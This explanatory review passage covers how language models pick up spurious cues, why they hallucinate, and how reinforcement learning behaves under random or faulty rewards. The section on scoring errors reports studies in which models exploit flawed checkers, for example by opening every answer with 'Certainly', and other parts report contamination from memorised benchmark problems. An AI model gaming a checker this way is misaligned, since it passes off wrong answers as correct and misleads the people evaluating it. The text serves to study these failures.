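Changing a trained network's input can reveal which features the network relies on, but not whether they are the right ones. Kirichenko and colleagues used grey backgrounds to test which features their network relied on, but they already knew from the way the data set was built that the bird was the right one. For the X-rays, a comparable experiment would be to X-ray the same patient at both hospitals. If the network's estimate changed although the lungs had not, it would be using the hospital as a cue. Arjovsky and colleagues connect intervention with their own method by describing a cause as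 something whose relation to the outcome stays the same under such changes. Several environments can then substitute for an experiment, provided that they happen to differ in the right respects.

### Sentence forms tied to subjects

Language models can learn misleading cues from the form of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of parts of speech, which they call syntactic templates. "Where is Paris located?" follows one such template, and many questions about other subjects could follow the same one. If most geography questions have one form and most food questions another, a model might use the form to guess what kind of answer to give.

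To test this, the researchers trained OLMo 2 models further on 21,606 examples made from pairs of related items in Wikipedia, such as a place and its country. The subjects were locations, people, organisations and creative works, and each kind of fact had its own sentence form. The researchers kept the wording neutral. For example, sentences linking a place to its country used the phrase "generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then tested the models on sentences in the form used for the same subject and in a form taken from another subject. The table shows the share of correct answers.

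| Wording | 1 billion weights, same subject's form | 1 billion weights, another subject's form | 13 billion weights, same subject's form | 13 billion weights, another subject's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same form | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase in a different form | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

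Putting the same pair of items in another subject's form roughly halved the accuracy, and the larger model was no more robust. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the form made almost no difference. However, the models mostly failed when random words filled the form, so the form alone was not enough to produce the answer.

The neutral wording makes these results harder to interpret. If a sentence states only that two things are associated, its form may be the best indication of what kind of answer would fit the training data. A model that changes its answer when the form changes might be using a cue that was informative in training, and this is a mistake only by the standard of the researchers' test. As with the 800 photographs, the examples don't determine which cue the model should use.

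Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained on these artificial sentences. One task was to judge the mood of a tweet. When the researchers reworded the instructions with synonyms, the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model fell from 85% on forms associated with the task to 48% on other forms. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 69% to 36%, but the researchers call this result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o's training included the relevant data.

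Part of the drop also comes from how the researchers sorted the forms. They counted a form as associated with an example if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and put the forms on which it had failed in the other group. A model that failed for any reason would probably fail again after a few words were replaced with synonyms, so we would expect some difference between the groups even without a link between form and subject. The experiment with artificial sentences is better evidence because the researchers decided in advance which forms went with which subjects. They recommend training on a variety of sentence forms within each subject, which would weaken the link in the same way as showing waterbirds on land.

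## Facts recalled by language models

A network that ignores the background can correctly label a photograph of a duck in a forest, because the duck is visible in the image. A question about a stranger's birthday contains no such clue to the answer. A model can recall the date only if it appears in the training text, and how often it appears there is nearly the only evidence for it.

Language models often answer factual questions with plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

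### Estimating what a text leaves out

Nobody can count the people whom a text fails to mention, but the text contains a clue to how often they would come up. Suppose it has N statements of birthdays. Remove one statement and check whether the same person appears anywhere in the rest. If not, the statement would have been new to someone who had read only the rest. Repeat this for every statement, and the share that would have been new is

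$$\text{singleton rate} = \frac{\text{number of people mentioned exactly once}}{N}.$$

This share estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next statement from the same source is about somebody who has not come up before. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works like a test on held-out data in which each statement is held out in turn.

If a text contains 100 million birthday statements, with 20 million people appearing once and 4 million appearing 20 times each, its singleton rate is 20%. This is the share of statements about people mentioned only once, who make up 83% of everyone in the text. A model could still recall all 20 million of them, because the rate estimates the share of new questions that will be about somebody absent from the text, here about one in five.

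### The arbitrary-facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues turn this estimate into a lower limit on a model's error rate. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of equally likely ones and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text contains no falsehoods and states each fact in only one way, although it may sometimes answer "I don't know". New questions come from the same distribution as those in the text. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, every training method produces a model whose error rate satisfies

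$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things are true, as when it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain.

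For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million statements the third term is 1.5 points, so if the singleton rate is 20%, a calibrated model must get at least 18.0% of the questions wrong. With a million statements this minimum falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum.

A direct calculation gives nearly the same result for a model that always answers. One question in five is about a person the text never mentioned, and a guess is right one time in 365. If the model recalls every other birthday, its error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.95%. The theorem needs δ because a model can decline to answer. The table compares three models that recall the birthday of everyone in the text and differ only in how they handle questions about everyone else. Its figures are for a text that never contains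 "I don't know".

| Response to questions about people not in the text | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| A date drawn evenly from the whole year | 19.95% | 0 |
| One date, with full confidence | 19.95% | 19.95% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 20% |

Kalai and colleagues calculate δ from all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364. δ is the difference between how often the model produces these answers and how often they occur in the source of the training text. The third model says "I don't know" in a fifth of cases, whereas the source never does, so its δ is 20% and the theorem no longer implies that the model must make errors.

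Training by prediction works against the third model. If δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by a common factor would reduce the loss, so gradient descent tends to bring δ close to zero. People also rarely write about a birthday just to say that they don't know it, so a model that imitates their writing will supply a date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage of training and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

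The proof connects writing an answer to the easier task of judging one. The first model in the table can judge an equal mix of true and random false birthday statements by accepting any to which it assigns a probability above 1 in 364. It then rejects every statement about people absent from its training data, including 20% of the true statements, so it misjudges 10% of the mixture. The paper's theorem is that a calibrated model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them, which again gives a minimum of about 20%.

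### Abstaining and scoring

Hallucination is avoidable in principle. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that developers keep training models to guess because benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring, and the tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

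They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a random birthday loses about nine points on average.

Simple arithmetic shows that current scoring rewards guessing. The paper uses a survey of benchmarks to support its causal claim that this scoring is why models still hallucinate. Testing that claim experimentally would require training similar models under the current and proposed scoring rules and comparing them. The proposed rule also helps only if the model is less confident when it guesses than when it recalls a fact.

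The theorem's conditions are a more serious limitation, because real text contains mistakes and users don't ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect falsehoods in the text to raise error rates further. Error rates could fall, however, if users ask more about famous people, whose birthdays the text repeats many times.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation in simulations that varied the singleton rate. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from near zero as the singleton rate increased. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved hallucination in some cases and made the model less well calibrated, the trade-off the theory predicts. They designed the simulations to fit an earlier version of the theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's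 *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The simulations confirm that trained models can follow the formula but do not show how many of a commercial model's errors it accounts for.

### Direct and indirect statements

A language model may complete one sentence correctly but be unable to use the same fact anywhere else. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu proposed that models store two kinds of knowledge. One is co-occurrence, which makes "Paris" likely after any text containing "France" and "capital". The other, which they call factual association, is knowledge that Paris is the capital of France.

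Zhang, Li and Wu invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions, and wrote them up in two ways. The direct version stated each fact in ten wordings. The indirect version used short passages that first assign colours to several cities, for example red to London, green to Paris and blue to Rome, and then state that the capital of France has the colour green. Each colour assignment holds only within its passage. The researchers then trained Llama 3 models and Gemma 7B further on one version or the other.

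After training on direct statements, the models gave the right city a far higher probability than other cities, but they gave it almost exactly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After training on indirect statements, they distinguished the affirmative sentence from the negated one. The negation test is weak evidence on its own, because the direct text contained only positive sentences, and a model that had overfitted to them might complete any similar sentence in the same way. The two training texts also led to different results on questions, shown here for Llama 3.

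| Type of question | 8 billion weights, direct | 8 billion weights, indirect | 70 billion weights, direct | 70 billion weights, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| The same with answers to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Which city is famous for its lions? | 52.5% | 97.5% | 36.2% | 95.0% |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% | 61.0% | 94.0% |
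| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% | 35.0% | 91.2% |

A simple recall test would not have shown the difference between training on direct statements and training on indirect ones. The larger model did no better than the smaller one after training on direct statements. On a set of real facts recently added to Wikipedia, training on indirect statements raised the smaller model's accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6% on questions that combine several facts.

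To find where the models stored the knowledge, Zhang, Li and Wu reset the layers one after another to their weights from before the extra training. In models trained on direct statements, simple recall depended mainly on the middle layers and multiple choice on the lowest third. In models trained on indirect statements, both depended on the lowest third. To use this difference in training, the researchers trained a model on direct statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it again on the same text. Accuracy on multiple choice rose from 58.2% to 71.3% in the smaller model and from 42.5% to 67.3% in the larger one.

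Training only the lowest third of the layers from the start did not produce this gain, and the researchers suggest that co-occurrence then settles in the lower layers. Training therefore tends to put co-occurrence in the middle layers when it can update every layer, but a developer could not rely on finding coincidental links there in every model.

The indirect text may also fail to remove co-occurrence. Within one passage, all the cities appear equally often with the country, but the wrong cities were chosen at random. If they change from passage to passage, the right city still appears with its country most often overall. Predicting the final colour also requires recalling the capital and then finding its colour, so some of the improvement may come from practice at combining two pieces of information. The study covered only further training of existing models, so the balance between the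 two kinds of knowledge may be different in a model trained from scratch.

### Links that the text never stated

If models store directly stated facts as separate links, they should know nothing about the relation between two items that never appeared together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that models often do encode such relations. They distinguish two ways of storing a link between items u and v:

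$$\text{lookup: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v),$$

where Φ gives each item's vector. In the first, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix W records which pairs occurred. In the second, the vectors themselves carry the information, so related items have to lie in similar directions.

A small example shows how the second method creates new relations. Suppose a text links Ann with Bea and Bea with Cal, and separately links Dan with Eve and Eve with Fay. As with the table of animals and plants, the links in the first chain are a sum of patterns. One pattern gives all three people positive numbers and contributes 0.5 to each stated link and 0.35 to the pair of Ann and Cal. The other has alternating signs and contributes 0.5 to each stated link and −0.35 to Ann and Cal. Together they reproduce the text exactly, with 1 for each stated link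 and 0 for Ann and Cal. A model that keeps only the first pattern scores Ann and Cal at 0.35 but Ann and Fay at 0, although the text links neither pair.

The main experiment used an artificial network of roughly 10,000 points, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a centre. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models on every link between neighbouring points. For some paths, they also trained the models to name the whole path from the centre when given its far end. They then tested the models on the same task with other paths, whose links the models had seen only one at a time.

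The hardest part is naming the first point after the centre, which may be ten links from the given end. With a lookup table, the model would have to learn to chain ten lookups without feedback on the steps in between, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. The models still learned the task, even when trained to name only that first point. Their vectors for the two ends of a path were closer together than vectors for points on different paths. The models failed when the researchers froze the vectors during training.

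Models trained only on single links developed a weaker form of the same arrangement, so the path questions strengthened it but were not necessary. The compression argument from Krestnikov's experiments does not explain the arrangement either, because for some of these networks of points, a lookup table takes at most twice as much information as the geometric arrangement. The researchers found that in a much simpler neural network that has only the vectors, training favours the strongest patterns even when there is room to store every link separately. They leave open why transformers do the same.

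These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang, Li and Wu, whose models could not combine two directly stated facts. Differences in training may explain this. Noroozizadeh and colleagues presented the links in both directions, which they found important for large networks, and trained on questions about other paths. The models in the earlier study had only a few worked examples of combining facts. Models may thus store useful relations that they cannot apply without practice. Consistent with this, the model trained only on single links could later learn the path task from examples.

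The evidence for geometric memory comes from symbolic tasks, and nobody has shown that language models store birthdays or capitals in the same way. If they do, the benefits come with a risk of false associations. A score of 0.35 for Ann and Cal is useful for tracing a chain of acquaintances, but wrong if taken to mean that the two have met. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention such hallucinated associations as a possible drawback and compare them to the illusory correlations that Saxe and colleagues described, such as the idea that the salmon can fly.

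### Surnames that predict birthplaces

In the arbitrary-facts theorem, nothing in a question hints at its answer. In real text, names often give such hints. A surname, for example, may suggest a country. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies how these hints affect methods for detecting hallucinations.

The researchers generated 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each, such as birthplace, university and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the program drew it at random from all possible values. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on text that described 10,000 of these people in 50 different ways each. To test for hallucinations, they asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training text and of new people made by changing a middle name. Three of their five detection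 methods measured the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities, and the other two examined its attention or its internal vectors.

When surnames carried no information, some of the methods worked well. As ρ rose to 0.9, performance fell sharply, and most methods could no longer identify hallucinations with reasonable precision. The same happened when the researchers added facts about the fictional people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights. They also tied the wording of a question to the person's profession, much as Shaib and colleagues had tied sentence forms to subjects. The best method, which uses the probability of the model's answer, had an AUC close to 1 without this link, but its AUC collapsed as the link grew stronger.

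Training a model to refuse did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added training examples that answered questions about unknown people with "I don't know". At higher values of ρ, models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, mostly because they refused more of them. Models with a billion weights did no better than those with 100 million.

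Error correction may explain this. When a surname already predicts the birthplace in nine cases out of ten, the model has little error left from which to learn the link between the full name and the birthplace, just as chilli gained little associative strength once peanuts predicted the rash. The model then has a weaker record of each person and less information to distinguish known people from unknown ones.

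The paper counts every answer about a new person as a hallucination, even a good guess. If ρ is 0.9 and the new people followed the same rule as the old ones, the birthplace suggested by the surname would be right at least 90% of the time, so a model that gives it with 90% confidence would be well calibrated. The detectors fail to distinguish a remembered fact from a good guess, and a user who wants the record of one particular person needs that distinction.

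The same point applies to the paper's mathematical argument. It uses kernel regression, as Farné and colleagues did, on data whose labels follow a pattern with 99% reliability in some regions and are decided by a coin toss elsewhere. With enough data, a model that generalises well gives new inputs in the patterned regions a confidence close to 0.98, so they all count as known under any lower threshold. A model with an extremely narrow kernel avoids this because it responds only to the training examples, but it learns no pattern.

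### Agreement between repeated answers

A developer who cannot see a model's probabilities can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This test works well for purely arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If a model has not stored a birthday and picks dates at random, the chance that ten answers agree is about 1 in 10^23, so agreement is strong evidence that it has stored something. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing.

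Checking whether a model repeats its answer loses its value when a single association drives every answer. Suppose a person's surname leads the model to give Moscow as their birthplace 95% of the time. Ten answers will then all be "Moscow" about 60% of the time, whether the person was born in Moscow or in Omsk. Since the agreement is equally likely in both cases, it provides no evidence about which is true. By contrast, if ten independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, all chose the same one of two cities, the odds in its favour would be 58 to 1. Repeated answers from one model come from the same weights and training text, so asking again only measures more precisely how likely the model is to give that answer.

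To look for this effect outside the fictional world, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They put each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how often the people and things named in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the answer:

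$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention at least one}}.$$

Like PMI, J corrects for how common each item is. The researchers divided the questions into five groups by J. As J rose, the models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence makes models more confident even when they are wrong. However, the averages appear to include correct answers, and the two names in a true fact may also often appear together.

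The detection results are better evidence because they compare right answers with wrong ones. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two models whose internals the researchers could examine, all five methods got steadily worse as J rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest J. This part of the study was observational, so questions with a high J might also differ in other ways that make errors hard to detect.

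One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The phrase "computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name also appears more often with the wrong society (a J of 0.0006, compared with 0.0002), so a program that relied only on counts for her name would have made the same mistake.

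## Reinforcement learning with random rewards

A language model can give the same answer ten times and still be wrong. In mathematics, a program can check the answer against an answer key. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a checker in training. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the scores with coin tosses, so training still favored some answers over others, but at random. One model still improved about three-quarters as much as it did with correct scores.

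### Why random rewards should cancel out

Shao and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for this kind of training. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in their experiments, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

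A is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 6?" four times, giving 102 three times and 112 once. If the answers are scored correctly, the mean reward is 0.75. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, so training makes the model more likely to answer 102.

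Now suppose a coin toss decides each reward. The advantages of the three 102 answers then add up to zero on average, because 102 makes up most of the penalised answers as well as most of the rewarded ones. For example, if two of the four answers get a reward, the advantages are +1 for those two and −1 for the others. In half of the possible cases, two 102 answers are rewarded and one is penalised, which adds up to +1 for 102. In the other half, one is rewarded and two are penalised, which adds up to −1. The average is also zero for any other number of rewards.

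Rewards assigned by coin toss still change the model at each step. These changes cancel out only on average, so a single training run can leave the model better or worse than it was at the start.

### How clipping could break the cancellation

Training usually takes several steps on one batch of answers before the model writes new ones. Clipping limits how far these steps can move the model away from the version that wrote the answers. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

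$$\min\big(RA,\ \text{clip}(R,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad R = \frac{\text{new probability}}{\text{old probability}}.$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of the range. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Once the probability of a token in a rewarded answer has risen by more than 20%, a further rise no longer increases the objective, so training stops pushing the probability up. In a penalised answer, training stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen by more than 20%.

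Clipping sets an upper limit of 2.4% for a token that had a probability of 2% when the model wrote the answers. If earlier steps have raised the probability to 2.5%, a high random reward can't raise it further, but a low one can still lower it, so updates now reduce it on average. For a token that started at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase, though it does block further decreases below 68%. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to write.

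The example does not show how large the effect is. A rare token whose probability falls below its lower limit also gets a net upward push. Clipping does nothing at the first step on each batch, when the old and new probabilities are still equal.

### Gains on mathematics tests

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. It solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, before this training. The table shows its gains, in percentage points, on that test and on the 2024 questions from AIME, a harder competition for American high-school students.

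| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 | 10.2 |

For the second row, the researchers kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so training still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. This explanation can't apply to rewards given by coin toss, which don't depend on the answer. The model also eventually gained 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was changed to 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, but it didn't change when it was never rewarded.

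Random rewards did little for Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models, and made some of them worse. The gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also shrank on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its answers, which could explain the difference between models. It did so in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%.

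The researchers then induced the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. One version of OLMo2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers and was less accurate with code than without it. Strengthening existing habits with random rewards can therefore help one model and harm another.

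Code is only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues tried giving rewards only to answers without Python. Under this restriction, rewarding the right format no longer improved MATH-500 scores, but rewarding wrong answers improved them as much as before. They mention less repetitive writing as another habit that training may have strengthened.

To test the role of clipping, the researchers removed it from the formula in some runs, and in others they took only one step per batch, so that clipping never applied. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers stayed roughly constant instead of rising. This supports their explanation, but the runs with one step per batch had only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. Some runs with clipping removed from the formula still reached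 high accuracy, depending on the random seed. The first version of the paper called the mechanism a conjecture, but the February 2026 version presents it as an established explanation.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

A second explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a set of problems published in 2025, it reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly.

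This is strong evidence that the problems were in the training data. It does not explain why random rewards help, since the model had already seen the problems when it scored 49.4%. Wu and colleagues found that the chat format used in testing was part of the explanation. The Qwen base models did much worse on questions in the official chat format, and random rewards mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also questioned the starting scores in this and similar papers. A low starting score makes any training that teaches the format look like an improvement in mathematics.

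Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model's ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from memorised problems. However, long calculations with random numbers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. If writing code or using a better format doesn't help with these calculations, the explanation based on habits also predicts no gain from random rewards.

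In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on uninformative or wrong rewards. When training rewarded wrong answers, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, while the complete texts, including the questions, became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo2, both became less predictable. They also copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the improved accuracy returned. From this and other tests, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers raised or lowered performance on the contaminated test.

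These interventions show that the layers matter to the improvement, but the way the study selected examples makes it harder to say that the model improved by recalling answers. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so a question that the model newly solved by writing code would also count as leaked. Shao and colleagues had found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a stored answer can't explain. The model stopped using code when they retold the same problem as a different story, so it may have memorised types of problem along with a way to solve them.

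### Disagreement over model strength

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They derived an upper limit on the effect of clipping under random rewards and concluded that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would be hard to attribute to contamination in one Qwen model. Some of their models were distilled (trained on the output of stronger models), so a Llama model in this study may differ a good deal from those that Shao and colleagues tested.

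Chen and colleagues propose that the result depends on the model's strength. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that a coin toss could reward, so random rewards do less damage. This is a better explanation of why a strong model might not get much worse than of why it would improve, because the coin tosses also penalise many of its right answers.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training two models on identical answers with identical random rewards. Both models were saved copies of OLMo2 with 7 billion weights. The earlier copy was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the later one after a further 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. Each copy wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and the researchers trained both copies on both sets, 16 times each.

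| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, points | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set. Since the two copies learned from the same right and wrong answers, the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference. Something in the later copy's weights must have made the same training more useful. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions probably don't explain the difference either.

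The comparison in the first two rows is weaker than it looks from the averages, because the best run gained 66.5 points and so contributes 4.2 points to the average of 4.5. The other fifteen runs gained only about 0.4 points on average, slightly less than the earlier copy did. The result in the last row does not depend on a single run, since the average without the best run is still 11.7 points.

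In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of the training questions with random tokens, so there were no right answers for the rewards to favour. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, random rewards raised the accuracy of a still later copy of the model on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction probably led the model to write as it normally does when solving problems, and some runs happened to strengthen useful parts of this behaviour.

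A combination of causes fits the evidence better than any single one. Memorised problems and an unfavourable question format inflated the original result, but gains on synthetic problems show that these cannot be the whole explanation. In each case the improvement drew on something the model had already learned. Researchers still disagree about how random rewards draw on that earlier learning, and clipping is at most one of the mechanisms.

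### Random and systematic scoring errors

Real checkers are more accurate than a coin toss but less accurate than a perfect answer key. They may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", or accept a program that passes a few tests but fails in use. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as format or a particular word.

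Suppose a checker accepts a share u of the wrong answers and rejects a share v of the right ones, both at random. Right answers then have an average reward of 1 − v, and wrong ones have u. The difference is

$$J = 1 - u - v.$$

In a simplified model that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, each training step changes the odds of a right answer by a factor that depends on J:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{\eta J}\,\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}},$$

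where p is the probability of a right answer and η is the learning rate. A perfect checker has a J of 1. If a checker reverses 40% of its scores at random, J is 0.2, and training needs five times as many steps for the same improvement. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J is 0 and the odds do not change on average. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

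Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, as this model predicts. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that they review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the scores for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all scores were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps or includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

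A systematic error can do much more damage than a random one with the same initial rate. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of a model's wrong answers. The first does so at random, so the model can raise its average reward only by getting more answers right. The second accepts every answer that begins with "Certainly", which 10% of the wrong ones do at first. If the model learns to begin every answer this way, it gets full reward for all of them, including the wrong ones.

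Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in arithmetic tasks. A checker that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a checker that accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", final accuracy was 64.3%. When a planted error worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Shao and colleagues had also rewarded the word "python", but accuracy rose because writing code helped their Qwen models solve problems. Both rewards strengthened a habit whether or not it led to right answers.

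A model can't exploit some systematic errors because it can't produce the condition that triggers them. When Zhu and colleagues replaced correct entries in the answer key with the model's own common mistakes, accuracy fell gradually, by 1.5 points with 10% of entries wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Networks trained on Krestnikov's texts learned false rules because the rules made the next words predictable. In reinforcement learning, false rules are further reinforced because the model writes its own training examples and produces more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

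The review's conclusions are based on a narrow set of models. Of its 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The contamination that Wu and colleagues found may also affect results from the older tests.

### What a reward needs in order to select

A reward makes the model more likely to repeat an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Training favors right answers only if the model writes both right and wrong answers to the same question and the right ones earn more reward on average. If all 16 answers sampled for a question are wrong, even a perfect checker gives them equal scores, so the advantages are zero. The difference in reward must also last as the model's answers change. A checker that accepts any answer containing "Certainly" may reject 90% of wrong answers at the start of training and none at the end, because the model has learned to use the word.

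A higher test score does not show that the reward met these conditions, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even with a J of 0. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends training with uninformative rewards as a control. On MATH-500, random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so by this standard correctness accounted for 7.7 points. This division is rough because the two kinds of training changed the model differently. The model's use of code kept rising with random rewards, but with correct ones it eventually fell as the model's reasoning in words improved.

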